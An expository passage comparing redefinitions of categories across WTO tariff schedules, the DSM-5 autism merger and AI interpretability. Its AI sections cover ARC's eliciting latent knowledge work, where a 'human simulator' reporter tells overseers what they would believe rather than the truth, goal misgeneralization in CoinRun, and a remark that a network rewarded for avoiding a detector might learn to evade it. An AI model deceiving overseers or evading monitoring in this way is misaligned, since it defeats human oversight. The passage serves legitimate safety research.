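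The WTO panel ruled against the EU on all three products in August 2010. It held that a device that fits one of the descriptions is duty-free whichever code the EU assigns to it. It found that the EU was taxing at least some monitors it had promised not to tax, though it did not conclude that every flat screen was duty-free. The ability to show pictures from another source did not by itself exclude a monitor. Similarly, additional features or newer ways of connecting to the Internet did not by themselves exclude a set-top box.

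The WTO panel report *European Communities and Its Member States* (2010) follows the usual order for interpreting treaties. For monitors, the panel began with the ordinary meaning of the words, and discussed "for" separately. For set-top boxes, it also considered the significance of a colon. It then looked at the context, including other countries' schedules, and at the purpose of the agreement. After that, it examined how countries had classified the products after 1996. Finally, it turned to papers from the negotiations and to the state of technology at the time.

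WTO members adopted the report in September 2010. The EU confirmed the following month that it intended to comply, according to the European Commission's *Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products*.

### Translating against someone's interest

The readings that the EU defended all allowed it to charge more duty, and the complainants' readings all helped their exporters. This is not evidence that either side was insincere or wrong. But asking those who wrote the tariff promises what they meant, which worked reasonably well for hospital quality measures, would have settled nothing here, because they were the parties to the dispute.

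The negotiators of 1996 may not have shared an intention that later readers could discover. They had described some products in words because they couldn't agree on codes, and the vagueness helped them reach a deal. They plainly meant to free computer monitors from duty without freeing all televisions, but they didn't have to decide how to treat a device that was partly both.

The agreement's purpose is not much help either, because each side can describe it accurately in a way that favours its own case. USTR's *Executive Summary of the Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2009) describes the purpose as fostering the development and spread of technology. That would justify removing duties on almost any electronic device, including many that the EU had deliberately left off the list. The EU could reply that the purpose was to remove duties only on the listed products.

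On one side's reading, any additional function would make a device taxable, so the promise would shrink every year as manufacturers added functions, until it covered only devices that were no longer sold. On the other side's reading, any connection to a computer would make a device duty-free, and the promise would grow to include televisions and perhaps refrigerators. Neither outcome seems fair, because the 1996 bargain traded one concession for others. A test based on a device's main purpose avoids both extremes, although it leaves more to argue about in each case.

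The panel's reliance on the text makes sense here because the words are the one thing both sides certainly accepted, and neither can change them afterwards. Sticking to the wording limits how far either rival can shift the promise by announcing a convenient purpose, whereas a maker of quality measures who does the same can defeat the measure's purpose for no good reason.

The government that made the promise also gets the first chance to interpret it, because its customs officers classify goods when they arrive. Feichtner describes a similar dispute over salted, frozen, boneless chicken, which the EU put under a heading with a higher duty than the one Brazil and Thailand favoured. WTO judges decided against the EU, and the WCO's committee later reached the same conclusion.

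An exporter who wins such a case has still lost time. The ruling on information technology came two years after the complaint, and WTO rulings normally require a government to change its future behaviour but not to refund past duties. A government can therefore gain by reading its promises narrowly, even if it eventually loses the case.

### Slow conversions and the 2028 edition

Feichtner reports that countries usually adopt new codes at the border before converting their WTO schedules. They then need a waiver, which temporarily suspends their obligation to respect the old schedule, and other members find it hard to check whether the duties they pay are within the promised limits.

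In early 2026, the WTO's *HS Transpositions* listed 536 conversions under its standard procedure. The WTO had certified 529 of them, and other members' reservations were holding up four others. These figures make the system look more up to date than it is, because they cover all revisions together and leave out conversions that nobody has submitted. The WTO opened files for 22 members' conversions to the 2022 edition in February 2026, and the list showed all but one as certified. It opened the file for China's conversion to the 2002 edition only in 2019 and last updated it in February 2026.

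The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028. The WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes 428 new six-digit codes and 172 deleted ones. Vaccines for people get their own heading, with codes for the diseases they target, and there are new codes for ambulances, ventilators and other emergency supplies. Plastic waste is divided into hazardous waste, waste whose export requires the importing country's consent, and the rest. According to the WCO's *Amending the HS*, the roughly two years between an edition's acceptance and its start are partly meant for WTO negotiations about concessions the edition might impair.

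Many of the changes split an existing line and should be easy to convert, but others move goods across existing lines. The WCO's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*, the official crosswalk, shows immature soya beans moving from the code for soya beans to one for other leguminous vegetables. A country with different bound rates for the two codes will need an extra tariff line or a new rate.

The crosswalk has no legal status, and for a few goods it lists several classifications. Members had disagreed about where these goods belonged under the 2022 codes, and the WCO's committee had never ruled on the question, so the crosswalk includes every classification that a significant number of countries were using. Two countries with identical schedules could both follow it correctly and end up with different tariff promises on the same product.

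Dietary supplements, which get their own heading, are likely to be the most awkward case. They were previously classified under so many codes, some for food and others for medicine, that the WCO could not list every one. Suppose a country has bound its duty at zero on medicines and at 15 percent on food preparations. If its customs officers have been treating fish-oil capsules as medicine, the country should carry over the zero binding to the new heading. If they have been treating them as food, it should carry over the 15 percent binding. A government that wants the revenue has a reason to claim that it treated the capsules as food, so exporters would be wise to keep their old customs rulings.

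## Asperger's disorder merged into autism spectrum disorder

An old diagnosis can be worth keeping after its category has been merged into another. In May 2013, the American Psychiatric Association published DSM-5, the fifth edition of the manual that American clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. The new edition combined four diagnoses from the previous one, DSM-IV, into *autism spectrum disorder*: autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder, a rarer condition, and a residual category called "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified".

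Public agencies and insurers had used the old names to decide whom to help. According to *Why the definition of autism needs to be refined* (Zeldovich, 2018), California provided services for children with autism but not for those with Asperger syndrome, while New York City provided them for both. The Association rewrote the criteria when it merged the names, so some people could end up with no diagnosis. If it had kept the old criteria, everybody with an old diagnosis would have qualified for the new one, and a promise to people with "autism" would have covered everyone it covered before, and possibly more people.

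### Who could fall outside

DSM-IV listed 12 symptoms, four each in social interaction, communication and repetitive behaviour. Autistic disorder required six, including at least two social symptoms and one from each of the other two groups. Asperger's disorder required two social symptoms and one repetitive one, without an early delay in language or thinking. The residual category was for people with severe social difficulties who also had communication problems or repetitive behaviour but didn't fit another diagnosis.

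The new criteria, which appear in Indiana University's *Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, require all three social symptoms: difficulty with back-and-forth interaction, with nonverbal communication such as eye contact, and with relationships. They also require at least two of four repetitive symptoms: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sensations such as sounds or textures. The old criteria did not include the last of these.

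Clinicians can now base a diagnosis on far fewer combinations of symptoms: 2,027 combinations satisfied the old rule for autistic disorder, and only 11 satisfy the new rule. *The Diagnosis of Autism* (Rosen, Lord and Volkmar, 2021) explains that these counts exaggerate the narrowing, because each new symptom is a broad principle that covers many behaviours.

A woman who has all three kinds of social difficulty and a consuming interest in railway timetables, but no other repetitive behaviour, could have received a diagnosis of Asperger's disorder. She doesn't meet the new criteria, which require a second repetitive symptom. If she also finds ordinary noise unbearable, that counts as the second symptom and she qualifies.

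The manual advises clinicians to assess people like the first woman for *social (pragmatic) communication disorder*, a new diagnosis for people who have trouble using language socially. But a law that promises services for autism doesn't entitle her to them under that diagnosis unless legislators amend it.

### A promise to people who already had a diagnosis

A note in the manual tells clinicians to give the new diagnosis to anyone with a "well-established" diagnosis of autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder or the residual category. Rosen and colleagues explain that the committee wanted to spare these people an immediate reassessment.

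The note protects people who already had a diagnosis, but it doesn't change the new rule. Suppose two sisters have the same symptoms as the first woman. A psychologist diagnosed the elder with Asperger's disorder in 2012, so she now has a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. The younger sees the same psychologist in 2014 and doesn't qualify, although she needs just as much help. Fred Volkmar, a psychiatrist who resigned from the committee, made this objection. He told Zeldovich in 2018 that the full effects wouldn't appear for 10 to 15 years, when the children clinicians were overlooking had grown up.

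Records that CDC uses to count autistic children show how much the note could matter. In *Comparison of autism spectrum disorder surveillance status*, reviewers applied both definitions to the records of 536 children in Atlanta. After weighting, 46 percent met both definitions, 44 percent met neither and 10 percent met only one. A statistic called *kappa* corrects such figures for agreement that would happen by chance:

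kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was 0.9 and chance agreement was about 0.5, so kappa was 0.8, which researchers call excellent. But some children met the new definition only because they already had a diagnosis. Excluding those children lowered kappa to 0.63.

A larger count, *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, covered 11 areas in 2014. About 3 percent fewer boys and 6 percent fewer girls met the new definition than the old one, but among children with no earlier autism diagnosis or special-education classification, 47 percent fewer did. The drop was also larger among younger children, who have had less time to get a diagnosis. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years* gives 17.0 cases per 1,000 children under the old definition and 14.1 under the new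 one. Of the 1,237 children who met at least one definition, 234 met only the old one and 29 only the new one.

These figures probably overstate what would happen to a child who went to a clinic for the first time. The reviewers worked from files, and many of the people who wrote them had no reason to look for symptoms that only the new criteria include.

### Rescoring old records

The same weakness affected the studies that first caused alarm. In 2012, Volkmar and his colleagues scored cases from the DSM-IV field trial under a draft of the new criteria. Zeldovich reports that only 61 percent of the people who had met the old criteria met the new ones. For Asperger's disorder, the figure was 25 percent.

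The old checklists did not cover sensory symptoms, so a researcher who used one to rescore the woman who can't bear noise would find only her interest in timetables and exclude her by mistake. Volkmar later co-wrote the 2021 review with Catherine Lord, a psychologist on the committee who supported the merger. It describes studies that rescore the old checklists as "not truly comparable" with the final criteria.

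*Application of DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which Lord co-wrote, used richer records and reached a very different result. It drew on detailed parent interviews and clinicians' observations of 4,453 children diagnosed under the old criteria. Depending on the sample, 89 to 93 percent met the proposed criteria based on the parents' answers alone. The figure rose to 97 to 99 percent when a symptom counted if either source mentioned it.

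Some of those who lose a diagnosis may never have had autism. The same study included 690 children whom specialists had diagnosed with something else, such as a language disorder. In one sample, the old criteria for the residual category correctly excluded only 20 percent of these children, while the new criteria excluded 49 percent. For children who were wrongly given the label, losing it would correct a mistake, although they might still need help.

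### Examining children under both definitions

Clinicians can avoid the problem of missing information by double coding in person, examining each child and applying both sets of criteria. *A Prospective Study of the Concordance of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria* (Mazurek, Lu and colleagues, 2017) did this for 439 children whose doctors or families had sought an autism assessment. Of those who met the old criteria, 89 percent met the new ones, but agreement was poor for Asperger's disorder and the residual category. The two sets of criteria gave different results more often for girls, older children, and children with higher IQs or milder symptoms.

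*Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study* reports a larger loss of diagnoses. Psychologists assessed 176 children under both definitions. Of the 98 diagnosed under the old definition, 65 (66 percent) were also diagnosed under the new one. The table compares these results with a 2019 Columbia Nursing analysis that combined 33 studies.

| Old diagnosis | Kept a diagnosis, new assessments | Kept a diagnosis, 33 studies combined |
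|---|---|---|
| Autistic disorder | 92% (56 of 61) | 90% |
| Asperger's disorder | 80% (4 of 5) | 77% |
| Residual category | 16% (5 of 32) | 54% |

Across all the old diagnoses, an estimated 79 percent of people kept a diagnosis. In the residual category, the estimated loss was 46 percent, with a plausible range of 35 to 58 percent. The Columbia researchers called this loss statistically insignificant, but their test seems to have compared it with 50 percent rather than zero, so the result gives no reason to doubt that many people in this category would lose their diagnosis.

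Individual studies vary widely. *The Effects of DSM-5 Criteria on Number of Individuals Diagnosed with Autism* (Smith, Reichow and Volkmar, 2015) reviewed 25 articles, most of which found that 50 to 75 percent of people would keep a diagnosis. Part of the variation comes from the mix of patients. On the combined figures above, a sample with 80 percent autistic disorder and 10 percent in each of the other two categories would lose 15 percent of its diagnoses. A sample with 20 percent autistic disorder and 40 percent in each of the other two would lose 30 percent, even if every clinician applied the criteria identically.

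The quality of the original diagnosis also matters, as the Columbia researchers found the smallest discrepancies where a team of physicians and psychologists had made it. People's difficulties can also change over time. In *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder*, 97.3 percent of a re-examined group met the new criteria. The rest had all been diagnosed with Asperger's disorder but no longer had significant difficulties in daily life. DSM-IV also required such difficulties for a diagnosis of Asperger's disorder, so these people might not have met the old criteria either if reassessed.

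Researchers disagree about which new requirement excludes people. In the study of 176 children, those who lost their diagnosis had fewer repetitive behaviours than those who kept it. But in the study based on parents' interviews, most of those who fell short lacked social symptoms, and only 75 of 5,143 children met the social requirement but not the one for repetitive behaviours. Long interviews about a child's whole history may turn up repetitive behaviours that a clinician would otherwise miss.

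It is also unclear how many people would qualify for the new communication disorder. The Columbia researchers estimated that 29 percent of those who lost an autism diagnosis would. But Autism Speaks' *DSM-5 Study Reveals Effects on Autism Diagnosis and Prevalence* (2014) describes a study in which the new autism diagnosis and the communication disorder together covered as many children as the old categories. Its researchers thought autism services were appropriate for both groups. That would solve the problem if the agencies that pay for services agreed.

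### Were services lost?

All these studies count diagnoses, and there is much less evidence about services. Valerie Gaus, a New York psychologist who treats autistic adults, told Zeldovich that nobody lost services after the manual came out. Many insurers used codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which still had separate entries for the old conditions, so Gaus kept using the old diagnoses for billing.

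This is one clinician's experience with people who already had a diagnosis, the group that the note protected. *Heterogeneity thwarts autism explanatory power* quotes a 2014 meta-analysis with much gloomier results. More than half of its studies found that diagnoses would fall by 25 to 68 percent, and the meta-analysis concluded that people "have fallen outside" the thresholds for state, school and insurance services. But it inferred this from the criteria, and many of the people in such studies could have kept their status under the note.

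Researchers would have to follow children who narrowly missed the new criteria, and record what help they got, to find out what happened to newcomers. These children may have lost less than the studies of symptoms suggest. Lord says families used to press for whichever diagnosis brought the services they wanted, and a clinician who thinks a child needs help can still look harder for a second repetitive behaviour.

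### Was the old distinction worth keeping?

The main argument for the merger was that clinicians could not apply the old distinctions consistently. According to Lord, the same child could receive any of the three diagnoses, depending on the clinician. Rosen and colleagues add that the categories poorly predicted how children would later fare, and that children diagnosed with Asperger's were more likely to be white than those with the other diagnoses. If an agency served one category and not another, a child's eligibility therefore depended partly on the family's choice of clinic. The merger discarded information, but much of it reflected which clinician had made the diagnosis.

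In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. Their agreement on autism spectrum disorder, measured by kappa, was 0.69, which the researchers classed as very good. Merging the diagnoses makes agreement easier, since two clinicians who would have disagreed over whether a patient had Asperger's or autistic disorder now give the same answer. The trials also would not reveal a problem if both clinicians excluded the same people who needed help.

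A meta-analysis of more than 50 studies, which defenders of the old categories can cite, found that people with Asperger's disorder had markedly different IQ profiles from those with autism. Rosen and colleagues reply that autistic people obviously differ, and the question is whether "Asperger's disorder" describes those differences reliably. This is a good argument against restoring the old category, but it doesn't show that one category is enough. *Subgrouping the Autism "Spectrum"* (Lai, Lombardo and colleagues, 2013) compares the merger to replacing "apples and oranges" with "fruit" and argues that research progress requires finding subgroups. Gaus found that researchers now use at least seven phrases, such as "cognitively able", for the people they used to say had Asperger's.

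The name also mattered to people with the diagnosis. Many of Gaus's clients had been diagnosed late, after years of unexplained difficulties, and the diagnosis had given them an explanation and a community. They felt that the Association was taking away part of their identity. Others welcomed the change. Julia Bascom, then head of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, said its members had always felt they were one community whatever the labels. Gaus's clients went on using the old name socially, which they could do without anyone's permission, though an entitlement is harder to keep without permission.

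ICD-11 also uses the single diagnosis but divides it by intellectual and language ability. To Gaus, one subcategory, for autistic people without impairment in either, sounds a lot like Asperger's. Clinicians can test both abilities separately, so this boundary may be more reliable than the old one.

### Profound autism

Some parents and researchers want a new division at the other end of the spectrum. Alison Singer, who heads the Autism Science Foundation and has a daughter with autism and severe intellectual disability, complained in 2018 that people with the diagnosis no longer had anything in common. In 2021, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term *profound autism* for people who need lifelong, round-the-clock care. The wider argument intensified again in August 2026, when the psychologist Uta Frith called for an overhaul of the diagnosis, according to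 *Has autism spectrum become too wide?* (Carey, 2026). *Autism Diagnosis Risks "Losing Its Meaning," Says Veteran Researcher* (IFLScience, 2026) describes widespread opposition to her view.

Researchers had been using widely varying criteria for profound autism. *Defining Profound Autism* (Pitney, 2026) reprints a consensus definition whose authors include both Singer and Lord. It covers autistic people aged 8 or older who need adult supervision to stay safe and well and whose everyday skills are far below their age level. They must also have an IQ below 50, or speak only in single words or fixed phrases, or both. Of the researchers, clinicians, caregivers and autistic people who voted, 76 percent agreed with the definition. Only 78 people took part in the final round, and the great majority were American.

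Lord's support for both changes is consistent, since IQ and speech are easier to measure than the difference between Asperger's and autistic disorder. But the size of the profound autism group still depends heavily on the definition. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports that the CDC now puts nearly 17 percent of autistic 8-year-olds in this group, down from 27 percent in its 2023 estimate. The new estimate takes everyday skills into account, which Matthew Siegel, who led the consensus study, says contributed to the drop. An agency that had planned places for 270 of every 1,000 autistic children would now plan for about 170, even if the children's needs had not changed.

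In *Profound Concerns about “Profound Autism”*, Kapp (2023) opposes the category. He argues that people who speak very little can still communicate, especially with responsive partners, and can speak up for their own interests. He also argues that they need nonverbal tests to show what they can do. If Kapp is right, an IQ score below 50 may sometimes reflect the wrong test.

Splitting a category can be harmless to existing entitlements if both new groups keep them, as new tariff lines keep the old rate. But supporters want the new category partly to direct more help to the people in it, and with a fixed budget that could leave less for others. The researchers proposed their definition for research and warn that differences in access to tests and services limit its use elsewhere. If an agency used it anyway to allocate round-the-clock care, a man with an IQ of 60 who speaks in sentences but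 runs into traffic whenever he is alone would not qualify, although he needs the same supervision as someone who does.

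## Concepts located inside neural networks

Nobody writes down a neural network's concepts, so they can't simply be read and compared like psychiatrists' old and new criteria for autism. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well, and whatever concepts it then uses exist only as patterns in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Someone who wants the network to keep a diamond safe has to find the pattern, if there is one, that corresponds to the diamond being safe.

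The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### Two kinds of reporter

The vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* has a security system with two parts. A network called the *predictor* takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. A search program tries many sequences and picks the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

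Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief put up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond, then walk out with the real one. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly get it right without representing the screen somewhere in its activations. ARC wants to extract this information.

The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

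Training might produce a *direct translator*, which converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks whether they are inside the room. It translates the network's concepts, which are the new ones, back into ours, which are the old ones.

Training might instead produce a *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. Both reporters fit correct labels equally well, but occasional labelling mistakes favour the human simulator because it reproduces them.

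### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC tests ideas on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which training could still produce the human simulator. One such situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal.

One idea for collecting better answers is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only a few of the others will conclude that nobody tampered with the camera, so a simulation of that observer fails in training. But a simulation of an observer who checks all hundred passes. That simulation would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

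AI assistants could teach the operators more physics. ARC replies that training a network to predict may take far fewer resources than training assistants to explain everything the network has learned, so people would still understand less than the network. People could also have a computer search for the model of the world that predicts best, and then adopt that model. In the worst case, it contains nothing recognizable as a diamond or a thief, and the people using it are no better able to tell whether the diamond is safe.

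Other proposals accept that both reporters fit the data, and penalize some feature of the human simulator.

| Penalize reporters that | Why this might help | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| are complex | It has to contain a whole model of human beliefs | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complex still |
| need a lot of computation | It has to work out a person's beliefs for every question | That may take less work than reading a huge predictor |
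| use late stages of the predictor's computation | It needs the finished video | What people will believe may be clear before what is true |
| work with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It could check for one particular predictor and answer nonsense for the rest |
| answer inconsistently across similar cases | It reports tampering only when people could see it | It could learn to look consistent |

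The third counterexample involves a thief who disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is disabled, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, although nobody knows yet whether it will be. A reporter under pressure to answer early can base its answer on what people will believe, without waiting to find out whether the diamond is safe.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas that survived the known counterexamples. ARC suspected that better data alone would not be enough and that a solution would have to depend on the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes.

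Several entrants imagined a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. Each theft is almost the same event as the one before, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers. A human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe" once the video no longer shows the screen going up. A penalty for abrupt switches should therefore favour the direct translator, as long as similarity between activations matches similarity between events. It might not if the predictor stores facts in something like sentences, because inserting "not" would change the activations only slightly but reverse the meaning, and the direct translator would have to switch abruptly too.

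ARC acknowledges that its counterexamples may never come up in practice. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report, put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent. A network trained on human writing probably already has a concept of a diamond, which helps by shortening the translation. But it probably also has a model of what people believe, which a human simulator could reuse instead of building its own.

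### Can a few easy cases settle the rest?

In 2022, other researchers argued that an automatic translator with a safety guarantee would have to be implausibly powerful. Suppose a method always produces a conservative reporter, one that never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when it isn't, and that this reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not have labelled. Developers could then add its new answers to the training data and run the method again. If this works every time until no cases are left, the final reporter answers every question correctly.

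Some of those questions depend on what people value, and the original examples contained nothing about values. If an operation turned a dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule, its organs would look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use ordinary food. If the same operation were applied to a diamond in a vault, the owner would lose nothing. The geometric change is the same in both cases, but people want different things from dogs and diamonds. A reporter would seem to need to know this to decide how far to stretch the word "healthy".

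The researchers who made this argument said it did not prove that anything was impossible. Each round needs a new predictor whose activations contain something useful about the remaining cases, and this is a very strong assumption if those cases include every puzzle about dogs and diamonds. If the process stalls before resolving them all, the reporter may still have learned to label many clear cases that people couldn't, which is enough for a guard.

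Critics added that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" and the search program could then avoid such plans. The reply was that recognizing an ambiguous case also requires knowing what people value, since someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing odd about the dog. This reply is convincing for "healthy", but much less convincing for a diamond that a thief has carried out of the building.

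### A coin that was always next to the wall

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a broader version of the problem. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *model splintering* for cases where conditions change so much that previously valid definitions and concepts stop being valid. *Concept extrapolation* means safely extending a concept from the conditions in which a system learned it to new ones. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) applies both ideas to values and argues that AI alignment requires concept extrapolation.

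CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and tries to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, agents tended to run past it to the end of the level.

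One critic of Armstrong's account pointed out that an agent's concepts need not change at all in such a case. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs still has the same concepts when the world changes and it encounters a white cat. This distinction matters for preventing the problem, but the same problem with the objective remains either way. Two features that one reward had covered now occur separately, and the reward doesn't determine which of them counts.

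The standard remedy is more varied training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the last 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere in a level. The change is surprisingly small, but someone has to know beforehand which two features to separate.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without this knowledge. They trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then let it explore 50 levels with no reward and the coin in random places. Their program, ACE, compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person chose between the goals after looking at one picture of success for each. The agent then trained on the chosen goal, still without any real reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels.

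| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The third agent follows the same policy as an operator who keeps a craft within the mass limit on both readings of "mass". Without any human answer, it did better than standard training, although a single choice by a person improved the result further.

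Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent that scored 71.70 percent had extra practice on levels with the coin in random places, which may explain part of the gap between their scores. The experiment also had no agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so nobody can tell whether the ACE agent failed the other 28 percent of the time because it had the wrong goal or because of monsters and lava. The paper does not explain how ACE, a proprietary program owned by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, finds its candidates.

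According to Armstrong and colleagues, the DivDis method trains one network with several outputs, all of which must fit the labelled examples. It penalizes the outputs for carrying information about each other on unlabelled data, which pushes them towards different explanations of the labelled examples.

The company also built a test from photographs of faces. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". A program has to learn both classifiers that fit these labels, one for expressions and one for words, using additional unlabelled photographs in which the expression and the word sometimes conflict. When they conflicted in only 10 percent of the unlabelled photographs, the company's method scored 0.925, while mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. DivDis tends to work best when they conflict in about half of the unlabelled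 photographs.

Asking a person works in CoinRun because anyone can see which picture shows success. In the vault, the picture is the same whether the diamond is safe or a screen perfectly imitates it. A program might correctly generate both candidates, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond", but no picture would let a person choose between them.

### Moving a detector to a larger network

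Finding a concept in one network is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to carry it to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the same text through a smaller language model A and a larger one B. At a chosen layer, A represents each piece of text as a list of numbers h_A, and B represents it as a longer list h_B. The researchers looked for a fixed table P and a fixed list b such that

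h_A ≈ h_B P + b

Chen and colleagues simultaneously fitted a second map, from A to B, and penalized the pair if translating there and back did not return the original numbers. De Blanc's two tables for the corridor had a similar design, but Chen and colleagues also ran the same text through both models, which amounts to double coding and takes almost no work.

A *probe* is a simple detector for a concept. In A, it consists of a list of weights w and a constant c, and it reports that the concept is present if h_A · w + c is above zero. To use it in B, one translates B's activations back and leaves the probe alone:

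(h_B P + b) · w + c

Chen and colleagues tried this on eight yes-or-no classification tasks, using Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. On average, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few selected features lost more accuracy but recovered most of it after retraining.

They also transferred *steering vectors*, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They made each vector by subtracting the average activations on English text from those on text in another language, such as French. They transferred the vectors between two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language. On average, the transferred vectors made answers in the target language much more common. For some languages the transferred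 vector worked about as well as the model's own, but for others it hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better.

Another test starts a computation in one model and finishes it in the other. The measure is prediction loss, and lower is better.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Larger to smaller and back |
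|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

Translating the smaller model's activations into the larger model and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1 percent in every pair. The opposite round trip raised the larger Gemma model's loss by 13 percent. This is the same difference as between a split and a merge. The larger model seems to preserve the smaller one's distinctions, but some of its own are lost when its activations pass through the smaller one. A probe moved from the smaller model to the larger one this way can't respond to those lost distinctions, because it receives only the translated activations.

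The losses varied with the kind of concept. Chen and colleagues took sentences such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" and had another language model write versions with the same structure but a different subject. They called a feature *structural* if it responded to every version, as a detector for the last comma in a list would, and *semantic* if it responded only to some, as a detector for food would. In the GPT-2 models, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Objectives are usually stated in semantic concepts, so an average over all features is a poor guide to whether a particular objective would survive.

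A transferred feature can also gain a new role. One feature in GPT-2 small helped switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between words. It did the same in GPT-2 medium, but there it also helped switch attention on, which the researchers could not explain.

All of these models are small by current standards, and the models in each pair came from the same family, shared training data and split text into pieces the same way, so the successes are less surprising. The failures are more informative, because a language that doesn't transfer between two sizes of Gemma is unlikely to do better between unrelated networks.

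Developers also keep training a network after someone has built a detector for it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and colleagues that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, usually transfer between a base model and its chat version. Ordinary chat training doesn't particularly reward a network for changing how it represents a feature, but if developers rewarded it for not triggering a detector, it might learn to represent the same thing in a way the detector misses.

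### Matching without any shared text

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that translates between two models' text embeddings when there is no shared text from which to learn a map. Vec2vec gets a million embeddings from each model, and the two sets come from different texts. It learns to convert each set into a common form and from there into the other set's format.

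The translator is trained to meet three main requirements. A second network, trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating an embedding and then translating it back should return the original. Texts whose embeddings were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec's translations on 8,192 texts at a time, checking whether each translated embedding was closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to its embedding of any other text. Between models built on different underlying networks, this was true for 82 to 100 percent of texts. Comparing untranslated embeddings matched essentially none, and neither did standard matching algorithms, even though they were given the full set of possible answers. Between models built on the same underlying network, however,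 at least 99 percent of the embeddings matched without translation, so vec2vec's near-perfect scores there don't show that translation helped.

Like de Blanc's method, vec2vec relies on structure alone, so it would also fail if that structure were perfectly symmetric. Its success suggests that real collections of embeddings are irregular enough that there is only one good way to match them. Training is unstable, though, and the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. A later paper, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear maps for the same task.

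The translations became much less reliable on unfamiliar material. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on search questions and Wikipedia text, then tested it on tweets and hospital records. The table gives the share of texts it matched correctly for four pairs of models.

| From and to | Questions and Wikipedia | Tweets | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella (same underlying network) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
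| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| Granite to GTE | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

When embeddings were translated from GTR to E5, their average similarity to the correct targets was almost the same on hospital records (0.82) as on the training material (0.83). Hospital records probably resemble one another so closely that a translation can be close to its correct target and still match the wrong patient. Monitoring only the average similarity would not have revealed these errors.

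### Do the networks' concepts match ours?

Jha and colleagues build on the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a conjecture that sufficiently large vision models converge on the same internal representation. Their stronger version predicts that networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data, such as text, converge so closely that one can train a translator between their representations without matched examples. The results on Wikipedia text support this prediction, and those on hospital records suggest that the convergence is looser for material far from the translator's training data.

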